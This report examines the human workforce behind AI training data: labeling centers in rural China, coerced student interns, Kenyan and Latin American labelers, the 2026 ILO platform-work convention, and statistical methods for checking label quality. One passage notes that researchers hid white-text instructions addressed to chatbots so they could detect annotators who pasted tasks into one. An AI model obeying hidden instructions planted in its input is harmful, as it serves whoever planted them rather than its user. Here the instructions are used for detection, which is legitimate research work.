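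A separate program began opening similar centers in poorer counties around 2019. Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026) reports that technology companies, charitable foundations and local governments had set up 17 county centers by the end of 2023, in provinces such as Shaanxi, Gansu and Guizhou. The centers had employed about 5,800 people, nearly 70% of them women. Workers had an office and free weekends, and were paid by the piece.

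The 5,800 figure includes everyone the program had ever employed, an average of about 340 per center. Yang Jianghua, a sociologist at Xi'an Jiaotong University who has researched such jobs in 19 counties, thinks a small town can supply about 200 suitable workers at most. If both numbers are roughly right, many workers must have left and been replaced.

### A day's work in Qingjian

Qingjian, in Shaanxi, is one of the counties Yang's team studied. Sixth Tone's *Across China, an Unseen Rural Workforce Is Shaping the Future of AI* describes a center there in late 2023. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, had started the project with its own foundation and a women's charity. He Jie, a 35-year-old mother who trained as a nurse, compared photographs of the same stretch of road and marked changes in the signs so that a navigation service could update its maps.

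She reviewed more than 20,000 images a day and earned 4,000 to 5,000 yuan a month (about $560 to $700). In an eight-hour day, that is about 1.4 seconds per image. At 22 working days a month, she earned about one fen (a seventh of a US cent) per image. Her project required 99% accuracy, which allowed about 200 mistakes a day.

Labelers have to correct work that misses the standard. If the client pays only once for each image, a labeler who spends a day correcting a rejected batch earns nothing extra that day. Piece rates therefore make labelers bear part of the cost of unclear instructions they didn't write.

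Workers also bear some of the risk that orders will fall. Xia and her co-author found that orders were irregular and that people left when the work ran out. The center then had to recruit and train new workers when orders returned, while quality fell and rework increased. Local governments responded by paying workers while they waited for new orders. During a slump, centers sent workers to training sessions at the employment bureau, which were in practice labeling drills, and anyone who signed in got 50 yuan a day. When orders fell sharply, eligible workers could get up to 500 yuan more from an anti-poverty scheme.

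Keeping 200 workers ready this way for a month of 22 working days would cost 220,000 yuan, or about $31,000. A commercial vendor would have to pay that itself or risk losing the workers. The arrangement is a strength of state organization, at least for work that arrives in large, irregular batches. It also subsidizes the technology company, which can stop ordering work without losing its workforce.

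### Student interns

Vocational schools in China also supply workers, since their students must complete an internship to graduate and many have done it at a labeling company. One business owner told Zhou and Chen (2023, *China’s AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns*) that students made up 20 to 30% of the country's labeling workforce. A manager elsewhere put the share at his company at 60%. Both figures are estimates, but managers in three regions gave the same reasons for hiring students: lower pay and no social security contributions.

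The most serious allegation concerns Jiuquan, a city in the poor northwestern province of Gansu. Baidu set up a labeling center there with a vocational school, apparently in March 2022, and received 30 million yuan ($4.1 million) from the city government. Later that year, a student intern wrote on the mayor's online message board that the school was forcing more than 160 students to label data for Baidu, and that they would not get their degrees if they refused. Baidu told Zhou and Chen that it was not aware of the situation, that it put workers' rights and dignity first, and that it asked its contractors to do the same.

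The allegation comes from one student's post, and there is no sign that the city told the school to compel anyone. But the city government that received the complaint had also paid for the project, so it had a reason to want the center full.

Other students described similar pressure. Lucy, a computer science student in Shandong, spent four months of 2021 sorting audio files and tagging images for eight hours a day. She earned just over 1,000 yuan a month, about 80% of the local minimum wage, and her whole class had to finish the internship to graduate. At the company where 60% of the labelers were students, each student earned 3,000 to 4,000 yuan a month, and the school took 600 to 1,000 yuan of it. At Mengdong, a labeling company in Guizhou whose founder also runs a college, the students' teachers are also their managers, according to a teacher who also worked for the company. In 2021,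 1,461 students there generated more than 19 million yuan of revenue, or about 13,000 yuan each.

A compulsory internship isn't forced labor in itself. Nursing schools, for example, require hospital placements, and a student who refuses one doesn't qualify. In 2022 China ratified the 1930 forced labor convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. The convention covers work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty. Losing a diploma after years of study is a serious penalty, so much depends on whether a student could turn down the labeling job and graduate by doing something else.

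Lucy apparently had no choice. Another graduate, in southern China, had applied for her internship, where she worked 60-hour weeks drawing boxes on street footage for about $500 a month. Her classmates went to a car repair business instead, and she thought they learned more. She had chosen a bad job, whereas the Jiuquan student's claim, if accurate, describes compulsion.

The usual justification for compulsory placements is that students learn from the work. Rules that China's education ministry published in January 2022 prohibit schools from making interns do "simple, repetitive work", which drawing boxes for months appears to be. The rules also require employers to pay interns the minimum wage and ban schools from taking commissions. Most of the detailed cases predate the rules, but the center in Jiuquan opened afterward, and in 2023 two managers still described commissions as common.

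Students have few ways to resist. Jenny Chan, a sociologist who has studied factory interns, calls them "unfree labor" and points out that the teacher who would hear a complaint may be the one who sent them to work. Complaints sometimes work, though. A school in Zhejiang ended its labeling program in 2021 after students objected to the pay and hours.

### Kenyans working for American and Chinese companies

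American developers have often hired Kenyan workers through outsourcing firms. Sama, based in California, employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya and hired for Meta and OpenAI. Workers got $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, while OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, according to documents that CBS News reviewed. The workers' share was 12 to 16%, compared with about two-thirds for Mercor's experts. Sama also had to pay for offices and supervisors, so part of the gap is reasonable, but at least $10.50 an hour is a lot of overhead. Sama says its wage was fair for the region.

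Chinese companies hire Kenyans more informally. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarizes a Rest of World investigation, reports that the companies recruit through WhatsApp, pay by phone and use no contracts. The workers, many of them students, label video in shifts of up to 12 hours and earn as little as $5.42, or about 45 cents an hour for a full shift.

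He Jie earned about $3.60 an hour in Qingjian, eight times the lowest reported pay in Kenya. The comparison is unfair because He Jie's pay was typical for an experienced worker in China. Still, Chinese companies evidently think it worthwhile to hire abroad for simple work, although their government subsidizes labelers at home. If they do so because it is cheaper, a state program in rural China will struggle to be the cheapest supplier, even to Chinese customers.

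Neither arrangement gives workers much security. Recruiters look for desperate people in Nairobi's slums and present the work as a prestigious technology job, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*. One experienced worker said, "I can be fired any time of the day." Another had spent months waiting for work and received no county government pay during that time.

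### Disturbing material

Some of the material is horrific because models need examples of whatever they are supposed to recognize or describe. A model that writes autopsy reports learns from thousands of labeled crime scene photographs. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeler, told the news agency AFP about spending whole days looking at dead bodies without any mental health support. Casilli reprinted the story in *New Report by AFP*.

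Michael Geoffrey Asia annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then worked a second job writing sexual messages while posing as a chatbot. He told 404 Media that after months of this he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026). In China, a team made up mostly of female vocational students screened violent and pornographic content for the technology company NetEase in 2020. Their former manager told Zhou and Chen that after a day of it "you just wanted to wash out your eyes".

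Kenyan workers have repeatedly sued their former employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, over low pay and psychological harm. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 people are seeking accountability. Some of them were content moderators, who remove banned posts from social media, but their work overlaps with data labeling because a moderator's decisions can also train a filter. Workers can at least sue an outsourcing firm that has an office and a payroll, but someone who got the work from a WhatsApp group may not know which company to sue.

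Kenyans have also organized. Workers at Sama in Nairobi started the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The Data Labelers Association, where Asia is now secretary general, wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the association's president, Joan Kinyua, pointed to campaigns that "name and shame" companies when the law doesn't help.

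Chinese labelers can't easily copy this. Li, a student at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, notes in a commentary that the International Trade Union Confederation puts China among the countries with no guarantee of workers' rights. A government that organizes labeling without independent unions probably faces fewer strikes and lawsuits, but it also hears less about problems in its centers.

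### Platform work in Latin America

Latin American labelers mostly work from home for platforms that pay by the task. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, surveyed 911 of them between 2021 and 2023:

| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
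| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| Main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |

The researchers found most of their respondents on one platform, Microworkers, which also sells tasks such as clicking "like" on social media. The figures therefore cover more than AI training and are weak evidence about experts who work for companies like Mercor. Respondents' reasons for taking the work varied widely. Many Argentines wanted dollars to protect their savings from inflation. Most Venezuelans used the income to buy necessities, and many had engineering or computing degrees that they hardly used in the tasks.

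The Brazilians most resemble the workers in China's county centers. Almost two-thirds of the women were mothers or guardians, and they fitted the tasks between household duties. The Brazilians had no center or manager, and new tasks appeared during their clients' working hours, so more than a quarter started in the early morning. They worked about 15.5 hours a week and earned an average of $112 a month, or $1.67 an hour.

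That is slightly above the Brazilian minimum wage. Average household income in the survey was $359 a month, about 1.4 times the minimum, so the minimum was roughly $256 a month, or $1.35 an hour for a 44-hour week. The more serious problem was a shortage of paid work. In Argentina, too, volatile demand made full-time platform work risky.

A second study by the same group, *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025), compares France, Madagascar and Venezuela and finds that outsourcing companies with offices and managers offer steadier but less flexible work than open platforms. Workers were at a disadvantage under both because the developer set the standards and outsiders had little bargaining power. Giving everyone an employment contract would therefore solve only part of the problem. China's county centers tried to combine stability and flexibility by offering a regular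 workplace and hours that mothers could manage.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

In June 2026 the ILO adopted Convention 193, the first binding international treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) lists the United States and New Zealand among the opponents, and the United Kingdom, Bangladesh and Argentina among those that abstained. The convention covers online work such as data labeling, for both employees and the self-employed.

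A country that ratifies it has to make platforms pay on time and explain any deductions. If an automated system withholds a worker's pay or closes an account, the worker can request a written explanation and a review that involves a person. Employees must get at least the minimum wage where one applies, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Many platforms call their labelers self-employed, so the labelers' right to a minimum wage will depend largely on how strictly governments apply another article, which bases a worker's status mainly on the facts of the job rather than the contract's wording.

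Workers may also leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this right should allow an online worker to stop viewing harmful content. That would help people like Kanyugi, but psychological harm from such images builds up over months, and an employer could dispute that any one day's images were an "imminent" danger. De Stefano advised the workers' side during the negotiations, so his reading is probably generous to workers.

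The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) may not cover some of the worst arrangements. It defines a platform as organizing or facilitating work using "automated decision-making systems". A recruiter who hands out videos in a WhatsApp group may not be using any. A county center whose manager assigns tasks by hand might not count as a platform either, although the convention could cover it as an intermediary if the technology company's own software distributes the orders. Students who work without pay don't fit the definition of a platform worker, which requires remuneration or payment.

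The ILO had also planned a recommendation with detailed guidance for governments, but the negotiators ran out of time. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and campaigns for ratification are at an early stage. BWI's *Mauritius*, for example, reports that union leaders there met the labor minister in September to ask for it. Kenya's decision on ratification would probably matter more to Nairobi's labelers than the American vote against the treaty, because they work under Kenyan law.

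### Pay by local standards

The best defense of these jobs is that the alternatives are often worse. In Qingjian, He Jie earned at least twice as much as a typical government employee, who made around 2,000 yuan a month. Labelers in the rich eastern city of Hangzhou could make about 10,000 yuan a month, but moving there would have meant leaving her family or paying city rents. Before she took the job, she had been at home with postpartum depression, and a disability in her right leg keeps her from doing heavy physical work.

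Before labeling arrived, her county, Qingjian, put money into pig farming and fruit. Almost all of these projects failed, according to the center's general manager, who used to run some of them. About 70% of the labelers at the county's centers were mothers born in the 1990s. Many had grown up without their parents, who worked in distant cities, and didn't want to leave their own children behind. The center helped with childcare and allowed flexible hours. Yang thinks the social benefits of such centers often outweigh the economic ones.

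This is a good argument, though the evidence for it comes from people who stayed. He Jie had seen several colleagues quit because the training was too hard. Sixth Tone is also state-owned, and the project it described had government backing.

The defense applies much less well to the other groups:

| Workers | Approximate pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced labeler, Qingjian, 2023 | $3.20–4.00 | Sixth Tone |
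| Kenyans at Sama | $1.50–2.00 | CBS News |
| Chinese students at one company, after the school's cut | $1.60–2.00 | Zhou and Chen |
| Brazilians on platforms, 2023 | $1.67 | Tubaro and colleagues |
| Lucy, a student intern in Shandong, 2021 | $0.80, plus a dormitory bed | Zhou and Chen |
| Kenyans working for Chinese companies, lowest reported | $0.45 | The Decoder |

Lucy earned less than her local minimum wage, so her pay was low even by local standards. High youth unemployment explains why the Kenyans accept the work, but it doesn't justify withholding counseling from someone who looks at corpses all day. Counseling would cost a company that pays $12.50 an hour very little. Local wages don't excuse compulsion either, because a student who needs the job to graduate hasn't chosen it over the alternatives.

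### When the simple work disappears

The good jobs in Qingjian were already getting worse in 2023. He Jie could once earn up to 8,500 yuan a month with overtime, but by that autumn software was doing many of the simpler tasks. The center still had steady orders, but for harder work, such as planning routes or labeling text about banking and medicine. It raised its educational requirements, and some workers who had left school early quit because they found the new tasks too difficult.

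Since then, demand has moved away from the counties. The Initium article describes mothers whom AI "abandoned" after they had taught it to recognize apples, and its lead photograph shows the former project office of a sister company in Yonghe. The official employment figures could easily fail to reflect this, because the National Data Administration's count of 140,000 labelers covers the seven original pilot cities and can keep growing while places like Yonghe lose their centers.

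A local government has a few options, none of them very good. It can keep paying workers through the slump, but the 50-yuan training days were designed for temporary gaps in orders. If a model now does the work, the payments train people for a job that no longer exists. It can retrain workers for expert tasks, but Yang's limit of 200 suitable workers in a small town applied to ordinary labeling, and far fewer will know banking or medicine. Or it can look for other employers that need many patient workers with computers, such as call centers, but AI may replace those jobs too.

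State backing can also delay adjustment to changes in demand. A private labeling company with no orders closes or changes its business, while a community secretary who promised jobs to resettled families has a strong reason to keep the center open. This may be right for the families the center was built for, but it could leave a growing share of the state-organized workforce with skills that AI developers no longer need.

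India's labs face the same risk at an earlier stage, since they are still adding 120-hour courses in data annotation. Graduates who can only tag images may find the work gone before they start. Those who transcribe Manipuri or Dogri will probably have work for longer, because there has been little speech in these languages to train models on.

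## Turning many workers' judgments into reliable data

He Jie's client in Qingjian accepted about 200 mistakes a day from her. A client that wants fewer can have several people label each image and keep the most common answer. This is the simplest way to improve quality by adding workers, and a government that can fill a building with labelers can do it on a large scale. How much it helps depends on how often each worker is right and on whether the workers make the same mistakes.

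### Agreement between workers

Clients usually don't know the right answers, but they can measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often workers who label the same item choose the same label. Raw agreement overstates reliability when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two workers who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

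A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of items on which the workers agree, and pe is the share expected by chance, given how often each worker uses each label. Suppose two workers check the same 100 chatbot answers. Both accept 65, both reject 15, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 answers, so po is 0.8. Each accepts 75 in total, so pe is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so these two workers are less consistent than their 80% agreement suggests.

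Educated workers can do better than that even on a matter of taste. For *RAVEL* (2026), a test of how well models write, researchers hired 36 people with degrees, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. Two of them scored each text, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71. The five who agreed most with the others then rechecked all the scores the team planned to publish. Choosing checkers this way favors people with typical judgment, which is reasonable for prose but would be risky for a diagnosis that most doctors miss.

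A high kappa only shows that workers agree with each other. Two people who have learned the same wrong rule can reach a kappa of 1 and be wrong every time they apply it.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose three workers answer a question with two possible answers, and each independently has a 70% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. If each worker's accuracy is p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

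| Workers voting | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |

A majority vote of nine workers who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, is only about as accurate as one worker who is right 90% of the time. Nine opinions on a road sign cost very little at Qingjian's wages, but when the task requires lawyers at $100 an hour, it makes more sense to look for a more accurate lawyer than to hire nine.

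The right-hand column shows workers who are right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. This happens when the wrong answer is more attractive than the correct one. For example, a chatbot's confident but false legal advice may look better to a layperson than a correct answer full of qualifications. Expert data contains many such cases because developers order it to fix mistakes that are hard to see. In these cases, adding more nonexperts makes the result worse while making it look better supported.

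### Shared mistakes

So far the workers' mistakes have had nothing to do with each other. In practice they often do. If r is the correlation between two workers' mistakes, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they always coincide, n workers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. With independent votes, the variance is 1/n of a single vote's. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, and the formula gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance.

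At r = 0.1, 100 workers count as 100/10.9, or about nine, independent workers. A thousand count as 9.9, and no crowd can count as more than 1/r, which is ten. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a larger crowd's vote still gets closer to the truth, only more slowly, if shared influences never push workers below an even chance of being right. On items where a shared influence does push them below it, the vote fails no matter how many people take part.

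Several recent measurements of r come from panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Mistakes correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. The correlation was much higher, at 0.96, for three models that gave stock-trading signals in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026). Their majority was right 60% of the time, about the same as one model alone, but would have been right 65% of the time if the models had been independent.

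These numbers don't carry over directly to people, but labelers who share a trainer, a rulebook and an employer can make the same mistakes, as models from one family do. If a manager teaches 200 people that a parked bicycle counts as a vehicle, all 200 will label it that way. A common rulebook is often worth having because it usually makes each worker more accurate, but it also makes second and third opinions less useful.

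A cheap way to reduce shared mistakes is to send copies of the same item to different centers. Suppose workers' mistakes correlate at 0.3 within a center and 0.05 between centers (these values are invented). Five workers at one center would then provide as much information as 2.3 independent workers, while five workers spread across five centers would provide as much as 4.2. China has almost 40 pilot cities, so it could do this easily. But the National Data Administration (NDA) has given cities in the second batch different specialties and wants common standards, so fewer cities will be able to do the same task, and those that can will increasingly do it the same way.

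In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how seeing the same AI suggestions influences workers' choices. In experiments with 410 paid workers, five workers at a time chose themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to label quotations from community discussions. Some also saw labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen the suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they had. All five chose a suggested label 8% of the time without seeing the suggestions, and 38% of the time when the screen highlighted it in advance.

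The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Workers marked "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccine choices in 4 of 200 quotations when unaided, and in 19 when they saw GPT-4's labels as text. They didn't work any faster with the labels. An agreement statistic would have made the workers' labels look more reliable, when the workers were mainly agreeing with GPT-4.

In one arrangement the NDA wants to promote, a model labels data and a person corrects the labels. The experiment suggests that the person will often leave the model's labels unchanged. But the themes were open to interpretation and the workers were not specialists, so an engineer who checks crane sensor readings may be harder to sway.

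### Disagreement that is not error

Sometimes workers disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labeling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object to the habit of treating every disagreement as noise. They cite research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, and that men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women face. If four men and one woman vote on whether a street feels safe, the result mostly reflects the men's opinion, and the woman's answer is treated as a mistake if it differs.

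Disagreement can also mean that the instructions are incomplete. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) held workshops where journalists and activists discussed how to label news reports about violence against women. The participants worked toward what the researchers call a "tactical consensus", which was enough agreement to continue while acknowledging that differences remained. Such discussions are far too slow for labeling 20,000 road signs a day, but they make sense when people are still deciding what the labels should mean.

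A manager can often tell mistakes from real disagreement by showing a worker the same item again a week later. A worker who changes the answer probably made a mistake at least once, but one who repeats the minority answer and can explain it probably disagrees, and a majority vote would discard that information.

### Test questions, second opinions and weights

Clients normally combine several checks. The cheapest is to hide questions with known answers among the real ones. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), such questions made up 5 to 10% of each task, and the researchers rejected any submission that failed them. Workers also had to pass an English test and have a good record on at least 500 earlier tasks.

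Test questions suit high-volume work like He Jie's. If 5% of her 20,000 daily images were tests, she would answer 1,000 test questions a day. A worker with 99% accuracy would get about 10 wrong and one with 98% accuracy about 20, a gap that chance would rarely produce. An expert who writes ten legal tasks a week can't be tested this way. Test questions are also better at catching careless individuals than biases that workers share. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers failed about 12% of the checks, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who didn't.

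In double review, two people judge each item and a third decides when they differ. If each person is right 90% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent, the first two agree on 82% of items and the other 18% need a third opinion. The final answer is right 97% of the time, the same as with a majority vote of three people on every item, but double review uses an average of 2.18 judgments per item instead of three.

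A simple vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for a worker with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). That gives 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% worker should outvote five 60% workers.

The client still has to find out who the better workers are. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each worker's accuracy without an answer key. It starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item. It then counts how often each worker disagrees with those answers, separately for each type of item, and recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the better workers. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

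*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with majority voting in a simulation. With three labels per item from a pool of five expert and seven mediocre workers, majority voting recovered 85.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. In another version, workers made more mistakes on one type of item than on the other; for example, a worker might always recognize food but often mistake soap for food. Majority voting then recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%. This is a useful gain for no extra labor, but Dawid-Skene assumes that workers make mistakes independently and estimates their accuracy largely from their agreement with each other. If most workers share an error, it will give less weight to the few who avoid it.

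The most expensive step is expert adjudication, in which a specialist settles the remaining cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) argues for concentrating scarce experts on difficult cases instead of spreading them over a whole dataset. In that study, a small amount of expert input helped language models revise labeling instructions until the instructions outperformed those that experts had developed by hand. If this approach works widely, clients will need a few good specialists more than a large workforce.

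### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists also make many mistakes. The best-studied example is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the process. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted a question for review only if leading models failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed each question one to three times, and in a second round organizers and reviewers approved the final set.

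The organizers of *Humanity's Last Exam* did not expect reviewers to spend more than five minutes checking a question's reasoning (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Later audits found many faults in the exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* covers an audit by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine the physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong on every attempt.

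| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse, reported by The Decoder | biology and chemistry | about 29% wrong or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | the exam in general | experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disputed 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Zhai and colleagues | all 2,500 | 27% passed unchanged, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
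| Ansari and colleagues | 98 physics questions the model failed | 86 faulty |

The results differ partly because the auditors used different standards. Some of Alibaba's revisions only corrected the explanation, so the 46% includes more than wrong answers. The 98 physics questions were not a random sample, but the physicists judged 86 of them faulty, which is 43% of the full set of 202 even if all the other questions were sound. Even the lowest figure in the table is high for an exam written by specialists.

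Some faults were simple, such as a chemistry question whose numbers were inconsistent because it used incorrect molecular masses. Automatic grading adds its own errors. In PHYBench, another physics test that Ansari and colleagues audited, the grader gave a model zero for answering that a rope's tension was P/(3√6), although this equals the answer key's √6P/18.

The rule that models must fail a question probably made things worse. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions, and about 13,000 got through. Suppose that only 5% of the 70,000, or 3,500, had a wrong answer key. Nearly all of those would get through, because a model can match a wrong answer only by luck or by making the same mistake. They would then make up 27% of the 13,000. (This treats each attempt as a separate question, which is not quite right.)

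The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound questions stump them while the faulty ones still do. If models fail only 2% of sound questions, the same 5% of faulty submissions make up 72% of the accepted questions. This explains why some buyers of training tasks want to see a model succeed at least once, and why a state program could collect a million questions that no model can answer and still have very little of value.

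Thorough checking takes expert time. For the questions that Alibaba's team thought it could fix, two expert groups independently proposed repairs, and a third group chose between the proposals or combined them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a different process, in which contributors had to write out a full solution to each question. In several cases, this exposed their own mistakes. They could also inspect each other's questions, and they reviewed every question that no model had solved.

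### Workers who hand in a model's output

Workers may also use a chatbot for tasks that clients are paying for humans to judge. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 online workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that about a third used a language model. In a follow-up with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% with no precautions and 15.9% when the researchers told workers not to use AI and showed the text as an image to prevent copying.

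The summaries that looked machine-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also much more alike. A client who checks each summary separately might therefore prefer the work of people who broke the rules, and notice a problem only when comparing many summaries.

These experiments date from July 2023, and newer evidence suggests the practice has continued. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some. The researchers mostly identified AI-generated answers by writing style and suspiciously fast completion,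 neither of which is proof. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of workers on one platform said they used AI for open-ended questions.

Paid annotators on more specialized work have used chatbots too. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that one was caught doing so in a pilot project comparing research plans. The researchers then added warnings and instructions in white text, which a person wouldn't see but a chatbot would read if someone pasted in the whole task. One case doesn't show how common this is among experts.

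Undisclosed AI use also raises r. Suppose a third of workers copy the same model's answer, the rest work independently, and everyone is equally accurate. Two randomly chosen workers will both be copying about one time in nine, so the average correlation is about 0.11, and 100 workers provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

### Quotas, piece rates and certificates

A center with a volume target has little reason to use most of these checks. Suppose it can pay for 300,000 judgments by workers who are right 70% of the time. If it labels 300,000 items once each, 90,000 labels will be wrong. If it labels 100,000 items three times each and takes the majority answer, about 21,600 will be wrong, but its output falls by two-thirds. The first choice looks better in official totals, which are given in petabytes or numbers of datasets. This is an inference from the incentives, and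 testing it would require comparing error rates at centers with different targets.

The effect of piece rates is also inferred. Piece rates reward speed, and at 1.4 seconds per image a worker has no time to report that an instruction is unclear. Unpaid rework encourages care by penalizing mistakes that the client catches, but it penalizes disagreement with the client just as much, even when the worker is right. Munir and colleagues found research describing insecure workers who give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing pay. That evidence is mostly qualitative, and Schroeder and colleagues leave for future work whether pay changes how readily people accept a model's suggestions.

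The evidence on turnover is a little better. Xia Bingqing and a co-author found that quality fell when China's rural centers had to replace workers, though they gave no error rates. Stable jobs should also make it easier to identify good workers. Someone who gets 70% right on 20 checked items could have a true accuracy from about 50% to 90%. After 1,000 items, the range narrows to 67% to 73%. A center that keeps people for years can therefore weight their answers far more precisely than a platform where most workers do a few tasks and leave. It can also supervise workers, which should make it harder for them to paste in a chatbot's answers.

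The Chinese company's own bases were more accurate than most of its contractors, which fits the case for stable jobs. But the bases had closer contact with headquarters and may have done different work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stable employment.

The case for certification is the weakest. A certificate shows what someone knew on the day of the test, and Humanity's Last Exam drew its questions from people who already had better credentials than most certificates could offer. Tasks from experts the NDA certifies will need as much checking as anyone else's.

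Long training makes workers more accurate, but it also makes their mistakes more alike. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and the correlation between workers' mistakes from 0 to 0.3. In the voting model that *Unanimously Bullish* uses, three trained workers together reach 84% accuracy, compared with 78% for three untrained ones. But adding more trained workers cannot raise accuracy past about 88%, because their shared training makes them more likely to be wrong than right on the other 12% of items. Nine untrained, independent workers reach 90%. Most labeling projects can afford only two or three opinions per item, however, and at that scale the training is usually worth it. To reduce the remaining errors, a center would do better to add a few reviewers trained elsewhere than more of its own graduates.

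## How human data affects what models can do

Careful checking makes labels more accurate, and developers pay for it to get a better model. The clearest way to test whether checking the labels improves the model is to train the same model several times and change only the data.

People often conflate three claims about the results. The first is that the quality of human data affects what a model can do. The second is that human data is scarcer than any other input, including chips. The third and strongest is that hiring more people would remove the limit that human data places on models. A state workforce is useful only to the extent that hiring more people helps, but most experiments test only the effect of data quality.

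### What physicians added to machine-written rubrics

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the cleanest comparisons of training with and without physicians' corrections. The team, mostly at Ant Group, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on 7,034 medical questions from real users. One run used rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1, and another used the same drafts after physicians had corrected them. The team then condensed the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write new rubrics for the same questions. A final run applied the principles to 16,872 additional questions, without physicians reviewing each new rubric.

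| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench overall | Medical reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Machine drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

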